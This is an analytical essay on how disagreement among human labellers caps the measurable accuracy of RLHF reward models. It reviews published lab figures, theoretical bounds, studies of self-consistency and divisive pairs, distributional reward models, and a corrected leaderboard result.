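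The rate at which labellers agree can put an upper limit on their average accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that if one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right, average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement rate, where the average includes each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. This is because two labellers who are both right must agree, and under this assumption the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. With many labellers and 72.6% agreement, average accuracy is therefore at most about 85%. When there are only two options, labellers who are both wrong also agree, which lowers the limit for equally accurate labellers to 83.6%, the same as the upper end of the accuracy ceiling.

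The bound is only an upper limit on accuracy. If labellers all choose the same wrong response in every pair, they agree 100% of the time, so the bound allows an accuracy of 100% even though the real accuracy is zero.

Xu and colleagues compare this upper limit on the average labeller's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's. They show that a model's accuracy against the truth is at least its rate of agreement with the labellers' majority, provided that, when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit exceeds the labellers' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average labeller. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated the labellers' upper limit at 87.9% and the best model's lower limit at 91.9%, and were over 99.9% confident that the model was more accurate.

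The assumptions held on two tasks with known answers, in which ten labellers picked out the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. Average human accuracy was 83.6% for colours and 54.2% for shapes. When one labeller was right, the chance that another was also right rose to 85.0% for colours and 58.6% for shapes.

A reward model is much more likely to break the assumption about the model, which, with two responses, requires it to be right on at least half of the pairs that the majority gets wrong. Its training labels probably come from people who make the same mistakes. If those people prefer confident errors, the model will learn to prefer them too, and its agreement with the majority will overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of cases with known true answers, which is hard to do for matters of taste.

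## What laboratories found on their own held-out labels

In theory, a reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other. The best-known figures on how real models compare with labellers come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which published them between 2020 and 2023. These laboratories built their reward models on language models far weaker than today's, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The figures for disagreement among labellers are less dated, because disagreement depends on people and on how similar the two responses are.

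| Laboratory, year and data | Agreement between labellers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| OpenAI 2020, news summaries | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| OpenAI 2022, answers to customers' prompts | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| Anthropic 2022, conversations | about 63% (researchers with labellers) | 72.0% (Meta's model, helpfulness only) |
| Meta 2023, helpfulness | no comparable figure | 63.2% |

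In the three rows where the same study measured both the model's accuracy and the labellers' agreement rate, the two percentages are nearly equal. Those models probably still had something to learn from the labels, because the highest accuracy a model can reach is usually above the agreement rate.

### How the laboratories chose their labellers

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers choose among four Reddit summaries. A labeller and a researcher picked the same one only 38% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so kappa was about 0.17. In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of two-way comparisons, a kappa of about 0.54.

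Much of that improvement probably came from training and selection. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers then worked through a paid training set, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. The agreement rates therefore come from labellers whom OpenAI had trained, and partly selected, to agree with its researchers.

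Labellers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons they shared. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most skilled on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs that they had discussed. The 95% doesn't prove that nearly every pair had a right answer, because discussion can lead people to defer to each other as well as correct oversights.

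One of the difficult pairs summarised a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second, so a reward model could have matched at most four of the seven labels.

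Stiennon and colleagues also tried to clean the data. Removing labels given with low confidence made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't help. One would expect these results if most errors are random. Taking the most common choice of three labellers brought the labels closer to the researchers' judgment, but required three labels per pair.

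For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with the researchers. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore had no obvious benefit for agreement, although the agreement rate also depends on the pairs being compared.

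At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues chose labellers for the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. When the researchers made their selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers later labelled some of the same pairs and agreed with the labellers about 63% of the time, which they described as poor. Because the researchers matched the labellers' choices that often, the highest possible accuracy in predicting those choices must be at least about 63%. This figure doesn't measure how often the labellers agreed with each other, which could be more or less.

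### About as accurate as a second labeller

The most useful comparison is in an appendix by Stiennon and colleagues. They took both summaries in each pair from the same language model with the same settings. Otherwise, if one language model were much better than the other, a reward model could score well just by recognising which one wrote each summary. They then measured how often a labeller's choice matched that of another labeller, of the reward model, and of a panel of at least three other labellers.

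| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | Panel | Ceiling implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Reddit posts | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 68.6–80.5% |
| Large model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 70.8–82.2% |
| Large model after reinforcement learning, Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 60.4–72.8% |
| Large model, news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% | 66.9–79.1% |

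The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was about as good as a second labeller in all four rows. The panel was better than both in every row, and beat the reward model by 3 to 8 points. A panel can't beat the accuracy ceiling on average, so a better reward model was possible. How much better is uncertain, because the standard error of the panel's figure is about 2 points in the first row and 7 or 8 in the last two.

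The news result is less impressive than it looks for a reward model that OpenAI had trained only on Reddit summaries. A rule that always picked the longer summary matched the labellers on 62.4% of the news pairs, only 4 points less than the reward model. The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the accuracy of a smaller reward model, apparently by mistake, since the appendix lists that model at 64.8%.

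A reward model can also agree with researchers more often than its labellers do, because it combines the choices of many people and some of their mistakes cancel out. On about 320 of Anthropic's test pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

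Anthropic also tested its reward models on a separate set of comparisons it had written to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended response 86% of the time, while people in a Google study averaged 75%. This doesn't mean the model is a better judge than people in general, because Anthropic's researchers decided which answers were correct and the model had learned from labellers following Anthropic's instructions.

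A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labellers agree, but some researchers still treat that rate as the limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a language model to write scoring criteria for each request, instead of training a standard reward model. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The method reaches 65.7% accuracy on held-out pairs. The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% agreement allows accuracy of up to 82.7% on single labels, and possibly more if the test labels are majority votes. The method could therefore have 17 points left to gain instead of 6, in which case a better model might help more than better labels.

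### Close calls

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It also asked its labellers to rate how much better the chosen response was, and *Llama 2* reports the models' accuracy for each rating. The table shows each model's accuracy on its own test set.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
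| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

When labellers saw almost no difference between two responses, the models did little better than chance. The labels may have been close to random, or the models may have missed subtle differences that labellers noticed. Meta says that labellers also agreed with each other less on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who were asked again after three days repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. Both findings suggest that random labels explain part of the drop in accuracy.

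Without an agreement rate for each category, we can't tell how large that part is. The agreement figures for helpfulness in *Llama 2* come from a separate evaluation, in which three people compared finished chatbots on a seven-point scale. The figures range from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a measure that corrects for chance and can give partial credit for near misses. We can't convert them into an accuracy ceiling for the reward model's test set.

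The share of close calls in a test set can change the measured accuracy by several points. If the four helpfulness categories were equally common, leaving out the weakest category would raise accuracy from 66% to 70% without changing the model. Anthropic left out pairs with the weakest preferences, and OpenAI used only confident labels when choosing between its summarisation reward models, but Meta kept pairs on which labellers were unsure. So Meta's 63.2% doesn't mean that its reward model was worse than the others. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries.

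Better language models also produce more pairs of responses that are close in quality. In the summarisation experiments, agreement between labellers fell from 70.8% to 60.4% when both summaries came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.3%. The accuracy of ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell to 50%, no better than chance.

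Bai and colleagues similarly found that, in conversations, accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. They suggest this happens because good responses differ in subtler ways, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. If this pattern has continued, labellers today may disagree more than those of 2020 did, even if they are just as careful.

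A reward model that can't reliably predict labellers' choices on close calls can still be well calibrated if it gives the two responses similar scores. To test calibration, Bai and colleagues held out 35% of the data instead of the usual 5%, so that they had enough pairs at each score gap. The reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

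### More data and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, gaining 5 points would take about 23 times as many labels or a model about 7 times as large. The larger model is usually easier to get than that many labels, but it takes more compute each time it is used.

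These rates must eventually slow, because accuracy has to level off at or before the ceiling set by labeller disagreement. Neither Anthropic nor Meta reported that accuracy had levelled off. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that each doubling of data or model size added a roughly constant amount of accuracy, though the trend was less regular on some datasets, including OpenAI's summaries. Meta had collected over a million comparisons by 2023, and its reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data. These continued gains are further evidence that the reward models had not reached the ceiling.

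### Edited summaries and the preference for length

The summarisation project included a test with a clearer right answer. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without being told which was edited. In the appendix's figures, these labellers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83.7% of the time.

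| Effect of the edit | Labellers prefer the edited version | Reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, even though its total was similar to the labellers'. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model missed it 10 percentage points more often than labellers did. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, with a gap of 14 points. The totals are close because, judging from the averages, about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer. A rule that always chose the longer version would therefore have scored about 76% on this test.

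The labellers also mildly preferred longer summaries. When both summaries came from the large model before reinforcement learning, labellers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the reward model chose it 60.3%. The reward model's higher rate isn't by itself evidence of an error, because if 60% of labellers preferred the longer summary in every pair, the most accurate reward model would choose it every time. The edited summaries are better evidence of error, because most labellers preferred the shorter version and the reward model often didn't.

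Stiennon and colleagues also made deliberately bad summaries to test what the reward models had learned. The larger model preferred a summary to a version that swapped people's roles, such as who had left whom, 97% of the time. But given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it preferred the single title only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. A larger model can therefore be worse on unusual pairs even if it is more accurate on ordinary ones.

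Another test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, and the larger one 25% of the time. Most of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where that question is usually a good ending. On a held-out test with the same mix of posts, a model that favoured summaries with the question would usually be marked correct.

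### A reported accuracy of 95.2%

Anthropic released its comparisons as a public dataset, HH-RLHF, which other researchers now use as a test. Always choosing the longer response matches the human label about 53% of the time. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) reports that two language models with 8 billion parameters reached 57% and 60% when simply asked which response was better. Meta's reward models reached 72.0% on the helpfulness pairs and 74.7% on the harmlessness pairs. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Pairwise Evaluation on HH-RLHF (test)*, listed a 2026 result of 95.2%, compared with 72% for standard reward models.

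*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes a small network that read a language model's internal representations of both responses together and produced one number, positive if it favoured the first response. The order of the responses was random during training, but the preferred response always came first in the test. Kirin has since withdrawn the original result and gives a corrected accuracy of 64.7%.

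The network had developed a strong bias towards whichever response came first. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred response first and 19.2% with it second. In 76% of pairs, the network scored the first response higher in both orders. Averaging the scores over the two orders removes the bias and gives the 64.7% figure.

An earlier check had missed the network's constant bias towards the first response because it relied on a correlation, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. Kirin had swapped the responses in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap, which seemed to show that the network was responding to the content.

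Leakage between training and test data explains why a simpler classifier from the same project had reached 84.5% accuracy using the difference between the two responses' representations. The dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, and a random split often put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. Long conversations had also been shortened from the end, which removed the final responses and left 8% of the pairs identical. When all the data from a pair stayed on the same side of the split and long conversations were shortened from the start instead, accuracy was 61.5%.

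A standard reward model can't have the first of these faults, because it scores each response without seeing the other. Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. Leakage and shortened text can affect any reward model. The corrected 64.7% is also weak evidence of how accurate a model could be on this dataset, because Kirin trained only a small network on top of a fixed language model, whereas developers usually train the whole model.

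### New labellers and other datasets

Most held-out tests use new pairs but the same labellers. To test agreement with new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three random seeds. The reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the held-out group.

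The loss of 2.8 points suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the groups shared, and learned only a little that was specific to their own labellers. But the test was mild, because all five groups were hired for the same project, followed the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. People who had never worked for OpenAI might differ from these labellers much more than the groups differed from each other.

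In a slightly harder test, OpenAI's unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the older model it was based on, about as often as the original labellers did. This doesn't show how accurately the reward model would predict the new labellers' choices between two similar responses, because the test compared finished language models and the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was large.

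Accuracy can fall much further when the kind of data changes. Meta tested a public reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant. It scored 71.7% on OpenAI's summaries and 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, but only 53.8% on Meta's own. GPT-4 reached 58.6% on Meta's data when asked to choose the better response. Meta's helpfulness model reached 63.2%, with the advantage of having trained on Meta's labels and some of the public data. *Llama 2* also reports that accuracy can fall quickly as the language model changes, so Meta collected new comparisons from the latest versions before each round of training.

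*DualEval*, a more recent comparison, found a similar gap when it tested a private and a public reward model on the same 891 human votes, leaving out ties. With its four categories combined, the private model agreed with about 75% of the votes and the public one with about 62%. The private model may be better in general, or its training data may have been closer to these votes.

These tests measure agreement with labellers, not with the people who will use the language model. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers. They usually couldn't see why a customer had written a prompt or how the customer planned to use the answer, so a reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still prefer an answer that the customer couldn't use.

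## Why labellers disagree: studies with several labels per pair

Suppose 70% of labels on a pair favour the first response. Every labeller might be a little careless or undecided and have a 70% chance of choosing it, or 70% of labellers might always prefer it and the other 30% always prefer the second. Two different labellers would agree 58% of the time in either case, so telling the cases apart requires asking the same people again. Careless or undecided labellers would repeat their own choice 58% of the time, while those with settled preferences would repeat it every time.

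More generally, let pₐ be the chance that labeller a chooses the first response on any one occasion. If each choice is independent, then for a single pair

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement rate} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_a)$$

where Var is the variance of pₐ across labellers. A gap of zero means that labellers are interchangeable, so collecting more labels will reveal what they all lean towards. A large gap means that people differ in stable ways, and more labels will only measure the split more precisely. Self-agreement has weaknesses of its own. People may remember their first answer, and someone who overlooks the same factual error twice looks just like someone who doesn't mind it.

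### Agreement with others and with oneself

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured how well labellers agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels, then trained reward models on the labels. University students judged sentences translated into English from German versions of TED talks. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the items came up twice, always in different parts of the task.

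The results use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for any number of labellers.

| Task | Between labellers | With oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, adjusted for how each labeller uses the scale | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons of two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the comparisons, labellers therefore disagreed with each other 76% as much as expected by chance, and with themselves 49% as much. Roughly two thirds of the disagreement between labellers would have remained if they had all shared the same taste. This estimate is rough because self-agreement varied widely among the fourteen labellers.

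Kreutzer and colleagues argue that reliable labels make a reward easier to learn. They tested each reward model by correlating its scores with a standard measure of how little editing a translation needs to match a reference. The model trained on human ratings reached a correlation of 0.22, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on human comparisons reached 0.13. When they trained both kinds of model on perfectly consistent feedback from an automatic formula, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.13. The Bradley-Terry model did no better, so human inconsistency can't have been its main problem. The researchers suspect that it overfitted the small dataset.

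They also tried dropping the labellers who contradicted themselves most, which left eight of the sixteen raters and five of the fourteen who compared pairs. Alpha between the remaining labellers rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for the adjusted ratings and from 0.24 to 0.39 for the comparisons. The reward models' correlation hardly changed, rising from 0.219 to 0.234 for ratings and falling from 0.131 to 0.126 for comparisons. A translation system trained with the filtered ratings was no better than one trained with all of them. The filter made the labels more consistent but discarded at least half of them.

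### How often labellers split

Public preference datasets often contain only one combined label per pair. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four labellers compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five labellers each, who marked each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the difference between the two marks as a preference.

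| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Pairs on which labellers preferred different responses | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with a strong preference for each response | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The second row leaves out pairs on which no labeller had more than a slight preference. The weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so two labellers who strongly prefer different responses lower it far more than two who prefer the same response, one slightly and one strongly. The weighted kappa can't be converted into an agreement rate or an accuracy ceiling.

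A pair counts as divided if even one of its four labels differs from the rest, so the 39% covers pairs split three to one as well as those split evenly. The share also depends on the number of labels per pair. If 85% of people preferred the same response in every pair, 38% of pairs would be divided with three labels each and 48% with four. The number of labels may therefore explain some of the difference between the two datasets.

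Developers who downloaded HelpSteer2 would have seen less disagreement than this, because the original release left out pairs on which labellers disagreed strongly.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why labellers disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

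| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other imitates a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
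| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment of pets, or listing methods | 16% | 0% |
| Claimed inability | Declining a garbled sum, or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, since over 75% of it involved factors such as length, technical level or an unclear task, while errors were much less common.

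That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the labellers for their reasons or having them judge the pairs again. Labellers might split over a long and a short answer because they have firm views about length, or because they don't care about length and pick one at random. The researchers also categorised only divided pairs, so we don't know whether differences in length are any rarer where labellers agree. The taxonomy does show that most divided pairs give people a sensible reason to prefer either response. Clearer instructions could resolve some of these disagreements, such as how a chatbot should refuse, but not others, such as which nonsense verse is funnier.

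### Do strong preferences predict agreement?

If people who feel strongly usually agree with each other, developers could ask one labeller how strong their preference is instead of paying for several labels. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2 in which labellers rate the strength of their preferences from 1 to 3. For each labeller on 2,467 pairs, they set that labeller's choice aside, checked that all the others favoured the same response, and recorded whether the labeller agreed with them.

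| Average strength of the other labels | Choices tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger preferences predicted agreement, but these percentages overstate how often all three labellers agreed. When the labellers split two to one, the test counts only the dissenter's choice, because setting aside either of the others leaves two people who disagree. It counts a unanimous pair three times. The table implies that 118 pairs were split and 2,349 were unanimous, so labellers disagreed on 4.8% of pairs. Among pairs with weak preferences, about one in ten was split.

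A rate of 4.8% is so far below those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that the published file is probably missing many of the pairs on which labellers disagreed. The lack of any dissent in the 3,929 choices with stronger preferences also suggests this. If the publishers removed pairs whose labels were far apart, the file would show no dissent from two strong preferences, however often it occurred. In the fuller data from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% and 15% of pairs. One person's strong preference is therefore useful evidence about what others will choose, but it can't replace their labels.

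### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect pairs on which labellers disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every individual label, which has much the same effect as training on a soft label equal to the vote share. Ideally, the second version would give the two responses almost equal scores when labellers are evenly split.

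Training on every label, rather than only the majority label, made the model's probabilities less extreme. On MultiPref pairs where the labellers agreed, it gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 67%, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority labels. But its probabilities were no less extreme on pairs where the labellers disagreed.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong preferences on both sides has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The majority version scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and the version trained on every label scored 0.438 and 0.489. The score gaps were therefore, if anything, slightly larger on the divided pairs. Two much larger public reward models also scored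 below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400.

A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's marks directly behaved similarly. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 marks when labellers agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. Even when most labellers called a tie, the average gap was 0.86.

One likely reason is that pairs that strongly divide labellers often contain very different responses, such as a refusal and a full answer, and the reward model turns that difference into a large score gap. Even a three-to-one majority justifies a large gap. But when labellers are split almost evenly, a large gap makes reinforcement learning push the language model towards one side about as hard as it pushes towards an answer that everyone prefers.

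### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues also built a distributional reward model, which gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. For two responses A and B, the difference between the scores follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ is higher when more labellers call the pair a tie, and the model uses ρ only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference for A, and anything larger to a strong preference for A, with the same thresholds on the negative side for B. Training matches the predicted shares of these five labels to the shares that labellers gave.

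For example, two pairs could have differences with the same mean, 0.5, but standard deviations of 0.5 and 3.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly preferred | 2% | 37% |
| A slightly preferred | 48% | 13% |
| Tie | 48% | 13% |
| B slightly preferred | 2% | 12% |
| B strongly preferred | 0% | 25% |

Few people feel strongly about the first pair, while most feel strongly about the second but disagree about which response is better. An ordinary reward model with the same mean scores would treat the two pairs identically.

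To find pairs that divided labellers, the researchers looked for close means and large standard deviations. They compared this model with the earlier mean-and-variance version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which is trained only on which response won. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a classifier that predicts what share of labellers will give a response each of the five marks. It flags a response as divisive if both the lowest and the highest mark are likely.

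| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-mark classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

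The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. This did not reduce accuracy on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the classifier was about 2 points less accurate than the best Bradley-Terry model.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for a practical filter. If the detection scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of agreed pairs would catch only about 19% of the strongly divided ones. The model is more useful for choosing which pairs to send to extra labellers than for removing pairs on its own.

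Zhang and colleagues used the classifier in roughly this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' responses. They read the 50 prompts that the classifier rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots answered and others refused, and the grader always preferred the answer. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of these, one chatbot asked the user what they meant, and it lost in five of the six.

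### Labels without a preference behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many RLHF labels are not evidence of what someone wants, although distributional models treat them that way. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Converse attributed this to people answering without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude.

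Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes contain no information about values, and the researchers would exclude them or give them less weight. Preferences that people construct on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, fall in the middle. They contain some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. Genuine preferences stay the same over time and across wordings. The researchers treat misread tasks and similar faults as a separate problem, which better instructions or screening could fix.

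Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical responses to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive.

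The 44 cases show that labellers can be wildly inconsistent, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases that were inconsistent. For the same reason, 25 out of 44 is not the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about the content. It isn't surprising, then, that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

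Their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some labellers may have seen a real difference, but it is hard to think of a view of harm that would justify a difference of 100 points.

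Both datasets contain ratings of single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier, and that many of these choices probably reflect stable preferences. In the translation study, labellers were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing items than when rating them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

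### What the harm filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent labellers reverses the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but both figures overstate the filter's effect.

The filter keeps the half of labellers with the lowest inconsistency. To test it, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half reversed the judgment on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Removing any half of the labellers would probably cause some reversals, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so a random half would have been a useful comparison.

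The mean ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points. The overall mean lies midway between them, so removing the inconsistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 supposedly indicates weak preferences or none.

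However, the prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about theft range from a question about locks to a request for help with a burglary. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a within-theme variance of 800, while someone who rates them all 80 has a variance of zero. The first person looks less consistent but may have read the prompts more carefully. Dividing by the person's usual variance doesn't solve this, because someone who separates mild from serious requests in every theme will have a ratio near 1.

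### Filtering and minority views

The labellers this filter removed tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Across labellers, the inconsistency ratio correlated at −0.65 with the mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that unreliable labels make harm judgments too permissive. But a filter that mostly removes permissive labellers also removes their point of view, and the study's data can't show whether they held it sincerely.

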